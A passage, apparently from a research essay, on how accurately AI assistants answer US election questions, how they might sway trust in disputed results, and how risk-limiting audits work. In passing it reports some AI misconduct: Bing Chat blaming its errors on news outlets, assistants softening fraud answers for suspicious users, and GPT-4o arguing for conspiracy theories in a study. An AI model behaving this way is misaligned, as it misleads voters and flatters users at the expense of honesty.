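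In the Washington Post's test, 48% of guides did not say which congressional district the address was in. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026), published by the technology site Futurism, calls this "a nearly 48-percent error rate" at the top of the article, but these guides omitted the district rather than naming the wrong one. Of the 52% that named a district, 22% named the wrong one, so about 11% of all guides gave the voter the wrong district.

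The zero also overstates the assistants' accuracy. The two rounds of the States United test used different states and questions, so the zero is not directly comparable with the earlier 7% or 8%. During the second round, Google also began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, each with only nine words of text, which left almost no room for a factual mistake.

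### Why the error rates differ so much

Some questions are much easier than others. An assistant needs only one fact to give the date of the general election, because every state holds it on the same day. The rules for correcting a mismatched signature on a postal ballot vary by state and can change between elections, and five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave an outdated deadline for Arizona. Error rates can also differ by type of question within a single study. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, puts the error rate in the Dewey Square study at 5.1% across all voter questions and 13.9% for voting logistics.

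Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. De la Fuente and colleagues found that another 16% of English answers were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Counting those would raise the error rate from 12% to 29%. In the second States United round, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 89% of the time, and none of those answers counted as an error. Forum AI apparently counted an answer as wrong if it contained any mistake, which penalises long answers.

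A chatbot can also lower its error rate by saying less. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode named the wrong district least often in the Washington Post's test because they usually didn't name one. An omission is safer for the voter than a confident mistake, but it is little help to someone who wanted a voter guide.

Developers object that some researchers do not test the product people use. Dewey Square Group found that Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test used Claude's API, the connection for software developers, so some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Meta raised a similar objection in 2024, when expert testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election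 Information?* judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate.

The objection is reasonable, since five of the six models in the June test also answered through an API, without the banners and instructions that a company adds to its own app. But it probably doesn't fully explain Claude's poor result. Claude was also one of the two chatbots most often wrong in the Washington Post's test, giving the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. In the June test, 64% of its English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. ChatGPT and its models did relatively well throughout, so the ranking of the systems may be more reliable than any single error rate.

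Results also depend on when assistants are tested. OpenAI says ChatGPT was displaying voting information from Democracy Works by 20 October, months after the June test. Companies also change their products in response to tests. Amazon stopped Alexa from writing voter guides after the Washington Post told the company about Alexa's errors.

### Where the mistakes come from

Many mistakes come from bad sources. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a largely AI-generated website. The site's owner, who told the Post he was "just a guy with a laptop", corrected the page. Official websites can also cause errors if they leave old deadlines online. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only a third of answers without citations were complete. This suggests that searching helps, although the low share may also reflect the kinds of question on which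 models skip the search.

Some mistakes begin with the user. ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) quotes West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, who worries about voters in Harrison County. Seven other states have a county of that name, so a voter who leaves out the state may get correct instructions for the wrong state.

Only 55% of the June answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Most of the gap came from missing details. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave complete answers 42% of the time in Spanish and 77% in English.

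European tests are older and involved weaker systems. Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots regularly invented information about registration and voting, including election dates, though they mostly stayed neutral between parties. AlgorithmWatch (2023) studied Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and found that it often attributed its own errors to news outlets that had reported the facts correctly, so readers could easily have blamed the outlets. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, from AlgorithmWatch's later project on German state elections, reports that the research led to much more reliable safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot in German. These results are weak evidence about assistants in 2026, but they show that the problem is not due only to the variety of local election rules in the United States.

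### Assistants handle old fraud claims better than voting rules

The assistants did much better when users repeated false accusations. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked five leading questions per state about subjects such as noncitizen voting and insecure machines. The models refuted the false claims in these questions 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish, and supported them in 1% or 2% of answers. The Brennan Center also tested chatbots by posing as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and pressing the chatbots when they disagreed. In Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), the centre's Lawrence Norden says that every chatbot disputed every theory.

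Journalists and courts have examined these familiar accusations for years. In the June test, models were weaker on less specific worries. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's postal ballots, in North Carolina. Some caution may have been right, since it would be false to flatly deny that such things happen. The state ordered a new congressional election after a Republican operative ran an illegal ballot-collecting scheme there in 2018.

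Even a rebuttal that reaches the right conclusion can contain mistakes. Half of the responses in the Brennan Center's test included an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Many of the broken links led to federal government pages that, according to Norden, the Trump administration had removed. He thinks such errors could weaken the rebuttal. A suspicious reader who clicks on a link to evidence that an election was secure and finds the page missing might well wonder why, though nobody has tested this.

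### How often do assistants send people to officials?

A link to the election office lets users catch an assistant's mistakes. In the second States United round, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 39% of its answers. Google AI did so in 56% of its written answers and in none of its link lists, which sometimes included government pages but without highlighting them. ChatGPT referred people to the state site more often when they asked for their nearest polling place (88%) than when they asked anything else (34%), presumably because it did not have their address.

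Assistants referred users to official sources more often when the question contained a false accusation. In the June test, they did so in 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones. The rate was more than 90% for GPT-5.5 and Grok, but only about 40% for Muse Spark.

When assistants do warn users to check their answers, the warning may be easy to miss. Schaul and Duncan found that it often appeared below hundreds of words of confident, partly wrong detail. ChatGPT and Claude now add a separate link to a voting information service under many election answers, which is useful even if the answer is wrong.

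### From a wrong answer to a grievance

Suppose an assistant gives a voter a registration deadline that is too late, as Claude did for a Michigan district in the October test. The voter misses the real deadline, goes to the polling place and learns that they cannot cast an ordinary ballot. This threatens losers' consent only if the voter blames the officials, rather than the assistant or themselves, and then treats the incident as a reason to doubt the result. No study has followed anyone through these steps.

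Some evidence links voters' experiences at the polls to their confidence in elections and their later turnout. In *The Human Dimension of Elections* (2009), Hall, Monson and Patterson found that American voters who thought well of their poll workers were more confident that their ballot would be counted accurately, though people who trust elections may rate everyone involved more kindly. *The Downstream Consequences of Long Waits* (Pettigrew, 2021) links each extra hour in a queue to a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of voting next time. Neither study looked at people turned away because of bad advice.

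A bad experience probably affects trust in local voting more than trust in the national result. In Ritter's comparison of American counties, the gap between well-run and badly run places was much larger for losing voters' confidence in their own vote than for their confidence in the state's count. One person's wasted trip to the polls also affects trust much less than who won does. Such trips could matter more if a politician collected stories about them and presented them as a plan to keep supporters from voting, as Kari Lake and her allies did with Maricopa County's broken printers in 2022.

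Surveys would tend to miss this harm. Pew's poll after the 2026 midterms, for example, covered people who said they had voted, so it left out anyone who didn't vote because they had the wrong deadline.

Errors about how officials handle ballots could do more damage, because they can make lawful conduct look like cheating. In June, all six models answered incorrectly, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A federal appeals court had ruled against this in 2025. Someone who believed the assistant and then heard that officials were counting undated ballots would conclude that those votes were illegal. In Arizona, most models gave voters' deadline for confirming a mismatched signature as five business days after the election, but in 2026 it was five calendar days, which ended two days earlier. A losing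 candidate's supporters could think that the county had ended the period early to throw out their ballots.

Answers from some models also suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot. Doing so is a crime in some states under certain conditions, so a voter who followed that advice could break the law and then appear on a list of proven fraud cases.

All of this is inference. No prominent reports from November 2026 seem to describe an assistant's mistake causing a dispute or feeding a fraud accusation, though mistakes that make individual people miss a deadline may go unreported. People who don't use an assistant also make mistakes, and their sources are rarely perfect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine, though the study did not cover voting rules.

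### Election night and the days after it

The published error rates all come from before polling day, so they don't measure how accurately assistants report results. In the October test, though, all the chatbots commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on the outcome, when asked who was winning a race. This could mislead people during a count, because a market price is a forecast and can swing wildly as votes are counted. On election night in 2020, Donald Trump was briefly the favourite in betting markets before the postal votes came in. If an assistant had reported those odds as a lead, his supporters would have had another reason to think the election had been stolen overnight.

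News organisations have also named winners too early. In 2000, American television networks called Florida for Al Gore, retracted the call, then called it for George W. Bush and retracted that too. Viewers saw those retractions, but an assistant usually can't reach a user who has closed the conversation, so the user is left with the wrong answer until they ask again or hear otherwise. Arrangements such as OpenAI's with the Associated Press should make premature calls rarer, provided the assistant looks up the result instead of answering from memory. Gemini apparently answered from memory when it denied Charlie Kirk's death.

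During a slow count, two assistants may also give different answers because one has found a newer page than the other. De la Fuente and colleagues noticed that the same model could state a rule correctly in one answer and wrongly in another. A user might reasonably conclude that neither assistant has the final result yet, but conflicting answers could also make a tense wait worse. In Lockhart and colleagues' Arizona experiment, just learning about a delay lowered trust.

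Fake pictures may be the most direct danger. Norden's team showed the chatbots AI-generated images that supported election conspiracy theories, and all the chatbots were bad at recognising them as fake. They often called the images real, sometimes including ones they had made themselves, and linked them to actual events or credited them to real photographers. A voter who asks an assistant on election night whether a picture of someone stuffing a ballot box is genuine could therefore be wrongly told that it is, even if the same assistant had correctly rejected every familiar fraud theory.

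## Would doubting voters ask an assistant, and would they believe it?

An assistant's answers, right or wrong, affect only the people who see them. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 21% of US adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). These questions are about choosing a candidate and casting a ballot, not about fraud or the result, so they show only how many voters might think of asking an assistant.

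### Who asks assistants about elections?

A few weeks later, Pew found a much lower figure, with 8% of adults using chatbots for this purpose (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Question wording probably explains much of the difference. AP and NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and some people may count the summary above their search results as AI. Pew asked about chatbots that people were already using, so its figure better indicates how many had a conversation with one.

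In Pew's survey, 71% of people who used chatbots for election information, or about 6% of all adults, used them to check things they had heard or read about candidates or election issues (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Some of those claims were probably about cheating, but nobody has counted how many.

Use varies more by age than by party. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 17% of those planning to vote Republican for Congress expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those planning to vote Democratic and 9% of the undecided.

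There seem to be no published figures on how chatbot use varies with trust in elections, and the figures by party give only mixed evidence. Republicans doubt the count more than Democrats do and are at least as willing to ask a chatbot. But independents also have relatively little trust in elections, and 68% of them said they were very unlikely to ask one about candidates, a higher share than in either party. In the same poll, 56% of independents thought that neither AI tools nor the candidates gave accurate information about candidates. People who distrust every source may not bother to ask a chatbot.

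More people see AI answers in search results than in chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that six in ten adults read AI summaries in search results, while about half use chatbots. Search probably matters even more on election night, because when news breaks, 28% of Americans turn first to a search engine and only 1% to a chatbot, according to a Pew poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*. However, Google has switched to lists of links for some election questions, so a search about fraud may not produce an AI answer.

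### Why so few corrections reach doubters

In most of the experiments where corrections worked, researchers showed people the correction. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied what people read when nobody shows them one. They recorded the web browsing of 1,596 consenting Americans between September 2020 and January 2021. They then used a language model to identify the news articles that mentioned election fraud and rate how thoroughly each one challenged the claims.

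| Around the 2020 election | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Saw any article mentioning fraud | 48% | 55% |
| Saw an article challenging fraud claims with evidence | 36% | 45% |
| Average number of challenging articles seen | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| Average number of articles that did not question the claims | 8.9 | 5.5 |

Just over half of Trump's supporters therefore saw no article about fraud, whether it promoted the claims or rejected them. They still followed the news, viewing about as many news pages as Biden's supporters did. A few very heavy readers also inflate the averages. The typical Biden supporter saw two articles about fraud, compared with none for the typical Trump supporter.

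Trump supporters who did see a correction responded to it. In a January 2021 study of 3,847 Americans, the team showed some participants an Associated Press fact-check of five of Trump's claims. The fact-check lowered belief in false statements about the election by 0.2 points on a four-point scale, and the team found no sign that his supporters were more resistant than anyone else.

Lavigne and colleagues then estimated what explained why Biden supporters had seen almost 11 more of the challenging articles. The gap would have been 45% smaller if both groups had read about fraud in the same outlets, and 33% smaller if both had paid equal attention to the subject. Which articles people chose within an outlet accounted for only 3% of the gap.

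The browsing data leave out social media, television and news apps, so they do not show that Trump's supporters rarely heard fraud claims. Many of them believed the claims, so they presumably heard them somewhere. A person can hear an accusation in a speech or from a friend without opening an article that examines it.

An assistant that searches the web could make people's choice of outlet matter less. It can draw on newspapers that the user never opens, so two people with very different reading habits may get similar answers. It helps much less when people pay little attention to the subject. They can read an article by clicking on a headline, but to ask an assistant about fraud they must first think of the question. People who are sure that the election was stolen, or who don't care, have little reason to ask.

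Whether AI summaries in search results would reach such people depends on why they see so little now, which Lavigne and colleagues could not determine. People who are following their usual habits might read a summary that appears in their results, but those who avoid the subject because they dislike what they find would probably scroll past it. Unlike other assistants, Grok posts public replies on X, which can show an answer, right or wrong, to many people who did not ask.

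### Does it matter that the answer comes from a machine?

Americans say they have little faith in AI as a source. In the May poll, 14% thought that AI tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates did, and 36% thought the reverse. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that one in five adults considered it easy to verify information from AI. But people can say they distrust a source and still change their minds after reading it, so researchers have run experiments that give people the same text and vary only the stated author.

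For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. Some participants were told that an AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made them about one point less persuasive than the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of the labels did not depend on party, but older people responded more negatively to the AI label than younger people did.

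Conversations have given less consistent results. The label made no difference in the debunking dialogues that Boissin and colleagues tested. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which everyone talked to ChatGPT, but some people believed they were talking to a human expert or an ordinary person. All three groups became less certain of false beliefs, including the belief that fraud was widespread in 2020. Believing they were talking to a human expert increased the change, but knowing they were talking to ChatGPT did not.

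In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was an AI. Participants debated a Covid-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that the researchers presented either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist. Compared with a control group, belief in the theory fell by 7.9 points out of 100 under the AI label and by 13.8 under the human one. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral, which seemed to account for much of the difference.

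This result may be partly due to the researchers excluding 87 people who suspected that their human partner was not human, as those people may also have been harder to persuade. They resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not compare everything that could matter. Ballot and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that people are warier of machines when the subject is their health and that the public has grown more suspicious of AI in general. If general suspicion has grown, the more reassuring experiments, such as the one by Gallegos and colleagues in July 2024, may already be out of date.

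These experiments mostly compared the AI with a person who had no obvious political stake. A voter who doubts a count is more likely to choose between an assistant, a newspaper they dislike and a politician they admire. No one appears to have tested whether voters' belief in the same facts about an election depends on which of these three sources provides them. Voters could believe an assistant less than a trusted expert but more than the newspaper.

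### A neutral adviser or another partisan outlet?

One reason for optimism is that assistants seem impartial. A Republican who dismisses a fact-check in the *New York Times* may accept the same facts from a machine with no party, career or interest in who wins. Older research cited by Ballot and colleagues gives this some support. Strongly partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when the researchers credited them to AI instead of people.

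Assistants seem to persuade people mostly through what they write, rather than by appearing neutral. If apparent neutrality were the main reason, telling people that the same system was a human should have made it less persuasive, but in the labelling experiments this made no difference or made it more persuasive. Assistants can therefore use facts to persuade people who don't find a machine especially trustworthy, but an assistant that promotes a false claim can persuade them too.

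The opposing view is that assistants will split into political camps, as American news outlets did. Politicians have begun pushing them that way. Trump has signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. On the left, donations by AI companies and their executives have prompted a small "QuitGPT" movement.

Despite complaints about "woke" chatbots, surveys show that Democrats are now warier of AI than Republicans. In early 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful difference between the parties. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans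 were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Republicans may therefore be more comfortable than Democrats with the AI industry but more suspicious of ChatGPT.

Most people in that study who had read no warning about bias did not have strong opinions about ChatGPT's slant, so those opinions could still change quickly. The strongest warning included a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party. Among people who saw it, ChatGPT reduced agreement with an economic misconception by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, about 28% less than the 1.20-point reduction among people who saw no warning. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with it.

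The warning led people to write more and argue more, and they stayed in the conversation. But it also made them somewhat less willing to use AI to challenge their political and economic opinions again. That could matter more than the 28%, because voters outside a study can choose not to open the AI.

So far there is little evidence that partisans choose different assistants. ChatGPT, which 44% of adults use, almost certainly has many users in both parties. About a quarter of adults use Gemini, and at most one in ten use Grok. Newspapers and television channels compete partly by choosing which stories to cover, but an assistant's users choose the subject themselves, so the same assistant can serve supporters of both parties. Users of a sycophantic assistant may also feel less need to switch, since it already agrees with them.

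Voters could still plausibly sort into camps by assistant, and the browsing study suggests how that could do harm. Differences between outlets accounted for almost half of the gap in corrections seen, so assistants with separate audiences could recreate that gap if they gave different answers about fraud. But Truth Social's AI search tool, which belongs to Trump's camp if any assistant does, contradicted him about the 2020 election. A partisan assistant that contradicts its own side might even persuade people as a losing candidate's ally can, but nobody has tested this.

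Current evidence suggests that people are more likely to sort themselves among AI assistants by party than to treat AI as a neutral judge. But perceived bias weakens an assistant's arguments much less than one might expect. The larger danger is that people will stop asking, or will choose an assistant that repeats what their party says.

### How far could assistants move the whole electorate?

A simple calculation shows how much reach limits the effect. Suppose that 20% of voters use an assistant for election questions and a tenth of those ask about fraud. That is 2% of the electorate, or about 3 million people in an American presidential election. If each gains 0.163 points of confidence in the national count on a scale from 0 to 10, the average for the electorate rises by about 0.003 points:

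0.20 × 0.10 × 0.163 ≈ 0.003

The gain of 0.163 comes from Linegar and colleagues' prebunking experiment, and using it here assumes that an ordinary assistant would do as well as their scripted one. The 20% is close to AP and NORC's figure, but that figure includes people who had only planned to use AI. The tenth is a guess, since no one has measured how many users ask about fraud. The calculation also assumes that these people would otherwise have learned nothing, but some would have found the same facts through a search engine.

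The winner effect in the same experiment was about one point, some 300 times larger than the effect such conversations would have. The comparison is not exact, because the winner effect is a shift in Republicans' confidence relative to Democrats', not a rise in the national average. Even so, the conversations would do little compared with the ordinary effect of winning and losing.

Changing the inputs gives a wide range of answers.

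| Assumptions | Use an assistant | Of those, ask about fraud | Change per person | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 10% | +0.163 | +0.003 |
| Pew's usage figure and the smaller gain after the election | 8% | 10% | +0.077 | +0.0006 |
| AI search summaries included, with the gain among Republicans | 60% | 25% | +0.245 | +0.04 |
| Same reach, with an effect as large as a four-day course | 60% | 25% | +1.0 | +0.15 |
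| Assistant argues for fraud claims | 20% | 10% | −1.2 | −0.02 |
| Assistant argues for fraud claims, with wide reach | 60% | 25% | −1.2 | −0.18 |

The larger changes per person are rough conversions from 100-point scales. The gain of 1.0 is based on Stagnaro and colleagues' course for conservative Republicans. The loss of 1.2 is based on Costello and colleagues' conversations in which ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories. Neither study measured confidence in the count on Linegar and colleagues' scale, and a search summary would probably change confidence much less than a course or a conversation.

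Even if every losing voter had the conversation and gained 0.163 points, that would offset only about a sixth of a one-point winner effect. A large benefit would require much bigger gains per person, or repeated gains that add up during a slow vote count. Repetition is more realistic with an assistant people already use for other questions than with a fact-check they have to seek out, but no experiment has tested whether the gains accumulate.

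Assistants could reach far more people if they explained the count in reply to more common questions. Many more voters will want to know who is winning than whether someone cheated. An assistant that gives the current totals and adds that officials have not yet counted the postal votes would reach people before they become suspicious.

Large harm would most likely come from the same wrong answer reaching many people at once. Scattered mistakes in different directions partly cancel out in the average, but a change to a widely used assistant's instructions or training would push every answer the same way. People can also spread a single answer. If a party leader posted a screenshot of an assistant naming the wrong winner, millions of supporters could see it without asking the assistant anything, and the calculation above would not count them.

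## What should an assistant say when a result is really in dispute?

Losing voters should not accept a false result, such as the one Venezuela's electoral council announced in July 2024. An assistant's designers cannot know whether the next disputed election will resemble Venezuela's or the 2020 American one, so they need a policy that works for both.

### Five disputed elections

Austria's constitutional court annulled the 2016 presidential run-off, in which Alexander Van der Bellen had beaten Norbert Hofer by about 31,000 votes. Officials had mishandled almost 78,000 postal votes, for instance by opening envelopes too early. The court found no tampering, but it ordered a repeat because the mishandled votes outnumbered Van der Bellen's lead.

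Mistakes, not cheating, spoiled Berlin's state election in September 2021. Polling stations ran out of ballot papers or received the wrong ones, and some people were still voting after broadcasters had published exit polls. Officials certified the result anyway. More than a year later, Berlin's constitutional court annulled the whole election. The Christian Democrats won the repeat vote, overtaking the Social Democrats, who had come first in 2021.

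In Romania the dispute was about the campaign. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The constitutional court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later it annulled the election, citing intelligence reports about a covert online campaign to promote Georgescu. Elena Lasconi, who would have faced him in the run-off, condemned the decision. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

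In July 2024, Venezuela's electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but it never published results for each polling station. Every voting machine prints a tally sheet. Opposition witnesses collected copies from more than 80% of the machines and put them online. These copies showed Edmundo González winning about two-thirds of the vote. A United Nations panel examined a small sample of the sheets and found that they had the security features of genuine ones. The supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, still confirmed his victory.

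After the 2020 US presidential election, officials in Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand and then ran them through the machines again. Joe Biden won every count. Donald Trump and his allies lost nearly all of their more than 60 lawsuits. In 2021, contractors hired by Republican state senators in Arizona recounted Maricopa County's ballots and found a slightly larger lead for Biden.

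Disputes that end like the first four are rare, and most official results deserve belief. An assistant can therefore sensibly start by trusting the announced result and then ask how anyone has checked it.

### What evidence should move a careful person

The Austrian court compared the number of votes a problem could have affected with the margin of victory, which is a good place to start in any dispute. Georgia's hand count turned up several thousand ballots that a few counties had missed. Adding them reduced Biden's lead by more than a thousand votes, but he still won by more than 10,000. The comparison is harder to make in Berlin, where nobody could count the voters who gave up and went home. It doesn't help in Romania, where people disagreed about why Georgescu had won his votes.

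Officials carry out the first check themselves, in what Americans call the canvass. Before certifying a result, they compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, decide what to do with doubtful ballots and correct clerical errors. This catches honest mistakes but protects poorly against officials who want to cheat, unless the other political parties can watch.

A recount tests the counting more directly, especially if people read the ballots instead of feeding them through the same machines. But it cannot show whether eligible voters cast those ballots, because a ballot from an ineligible voter looks like any other.

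Courts can test a wider range of accusations, and lawyers risk punishment if they lie to a judge. In November 2020 Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani, who was alleging fraud in public, told a federal judge in Pennsylvania that "this is not a fraud case". But a judge who dismisses a case because the person suing had no right to bring it has not decided whether the accusation is true. Some of the 2020 cases ended that way, while in others judges examined the evidence and found it worthless.

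Observers can report what happened in the places they visited, and whether officials kept them out of others. Their reports are more credible if they have no stake in the result, but people with a stake can also produce good evidence. Venezuela's opposition wanted González to win. The government could have refuted the opposition's tally sheets by publishing its own, and had every reason to, so its failure to publish them is evidence for the opposition's count. The Arizona review is similarly convincing because the people who paid for it had hoped for a different result.

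### How 312 ballots can check an election

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the machine record. As Stark (2023) defines it, such an audit will not change the result if the reported winner really won, and if they lost, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result is no higher than a limit set in advance, called the risk limit.

IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), an international guide, describes one type of audit that compares individual ballots. Officials first draw up a manifest, a log of where and how they have stored the ballots. They then pick ballots at random, read each one themselves and check whether the machine read it the same way.

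*Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives a standard formula for when the auditors can stop. If every ballot they have checked matches the machine record, the formula simplifies to:

n = 2γ ln(1/α) / m

- n is the number of ballots to check.
- α is the risk limit, here 5%, or 0.05, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- m is the diluted margin, the smallest gap in votes between any winner and any loser, divided by all the ballots cast, including invalid ones. Here it is 2%, or 0.02.
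- γ is a number, at least 1, that determines how heavily mismatches count. The auditors must choose it before they look at any ballots, and a common choice is 1.03905.

Since ln(1/0.05) is about 2.996, the calculation is 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / 0.02, or a little over 311. So the auditors need to check 312 ballots.

A simpler calculation shows why so few ballots are enough. Suppose there are 100,000 ballots and the reported winner leads by 2,000. If that candidate did not win, the machines must have overstated the lead by at least 2,000 votes. Switching a ballot from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so at least 1,000 ballots, or 1%, must be wrong. The chance of drawing 312 ballots at random and missing every wrong one is about 0.99 to the power of 312, or 4.3%. If each error changed the lead by only one vote, there would have to be more errors, and they would be easier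 to find.

The size of the electorate does not appear in the formula, so a city and a large country with the same percentage margin need the same sample. A closer race needs a larger sample. With a margin of half a percentage point, the auditors would have to check 1,246 ballots.

Mismatches also increase the number of ballots auditors must check. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner, they must check about 68 more ballots if they read the paper ballot as blank, and about 341 more if it shows a vote for the loser. When a ballot is missing, auditors assume the worst about what it would have shown, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026). If mismatches keep appearing, the audit can turn into a full hand count.

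A 5% risk limit means that if the reported result were wrong, the audit would miss the error at most 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 5% chance that the wrong person won, but that chance is lower because wrong results are rare to begin with.

Real audits often need far more work because officials compare whole batches of ballots. According to Stark, Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, but a method he proposes would have needed only about 1,300.

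Auditors first need evidence that officials kept the paper ballots secure, because if someone has added or removed ballots, they may confirm a false result. An audit of this kind would have settled very little in Austria, Berlin or Romania, because none of those disputes was about whether machines had read the ballots correctly. An assistant can use an audit to answer a claim that machines switched votes, but not a claim that noncitizens voted.

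### Refuse, redirect, report or assess

Developers have roughly four options for questions about a disputed result. The assistant can refuse to answer, send the user to officials, report what the authorities have found, or assess the evidence itself.

An assistant that refuses to discuss any disputed election will not name the wrong winner, but it treats the American result of 2020 as if it were still open. A suspicious user may also take its silence as a sign that it is hiding something. Silence also helps whoever controls the other sources of news. A Venezuelan who could not get an answer from an assistant would still have heard Maduro's version on state television.

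Redirecting users to other sources has a better record. OpenAI did this during the 2024 US election, when ChatGPT received about two million questions about the results on election day and the day after, and sent people to news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters (The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability*). Users get a page that someone is updating, which may be more current than an assistant's own answer. States United favours sending American voters to official state websites because state officials are responsible for the information. That makes sense for deadlines and polling places, but it does little for someone who has heard a specific accusation, and it may sound absurd to someone who thinks those officials rigged the count.

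An assistant that reports what the authorities have found can answer the question without claiming to know more than they do. "The constitutional court confirmed the first round on 2 December" was a true statement about Romania, and it remained true after the court reversed its decision. But the answer needs the date, because a user who relied on it four days later would have been badly out of date.

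True reports can mislead too. An assistant could have correctly told Venezuelans that the electoral council and the supreme court had confirmed Maduro's victory. But if it had left out the tally sheets, users would have come away believing something false. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wanted its models to behave, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a person's understanding is lying by omission.

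Only an assistant that examines the evidence itself can properly handle a case like this. The table shows what an assistant would probably have said under three of the policies at a particular moment in each dispute. Under a policy of refusal, it would have given no answer in any of them.

| Date of the question | Redirect to officials | Report the authorities' findings | Assess the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
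| Austria, June 2016 | Van der Bellen won | He won, but a court is hearing a challenge | The votes in question may outnumber his lead |
| United States, December 2020 | Biden won | Recounts and courts confirm that Biden won | Biden won |
| Berlin, December 2021 | The Social Democrats came first | Officials certified the result, but there are complaints | The failures were serious, and their effect is hard to measure |
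| Venezuela, late August 2024 | Maduro won | The council and supreme court confirm that Maduro won | The tally sheets show that González won |
| Romania, 3 December 2024 | Georgescu came first | A court confirmed the first round after a recount | The count looks sound, but there are questions about the campaign |

The last column assumes that the assistant gets it right, but assistants make mistakes about ordinary voting rules and are bad at recognising fake pictures. *AI Pandering* also found that their answers about fraud soften for users who sound suspicious. People can plant false evidence online, and in the first days after a vote there may be little other evidence to find. An assistant that assessed every rumour on election night might wrongly report fraud in sound elections far more often than it exposed stolen ones, because stolen elections are much rarer in the countries where most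 of its users live.

An assistant should probably report what the authorities found, how they checked it and whether anyone independent agrees. It should rely more on officials whose opponents could inspect their work. Georgia's officials published county results, counted the ballots by hand with party observers present and defended the result in court. Venezuela's council published a national total without evidence that others could check. An assistant can explain this difference without taking a view on either government.

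Tests of current assistants reveal little about how they would handle a live dispute. De la Fuente and colleagues asked assistants leading questions about fraud and graded whether each answer refuted the claim, pointed to a reliable source and acknowledged the concern behind the question, such as wanting a fair election. Meta's Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers and Gemini in 18%. Taking no clear position is a fault when the claim is known to be false, as most of these were, but it would have been right in Austria in June 2016.

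### What the companies tell their assistants to do

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec comes closest to a rule for disputed facts. It tells the assistant to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, to avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view, and not to change a factual answer because of how the user phrases the question. It also calls refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda". However, the assistant is not supposed to persuade people unless they ask, so it can say that a fraud claim has no evidence but should not campaign against the claim.

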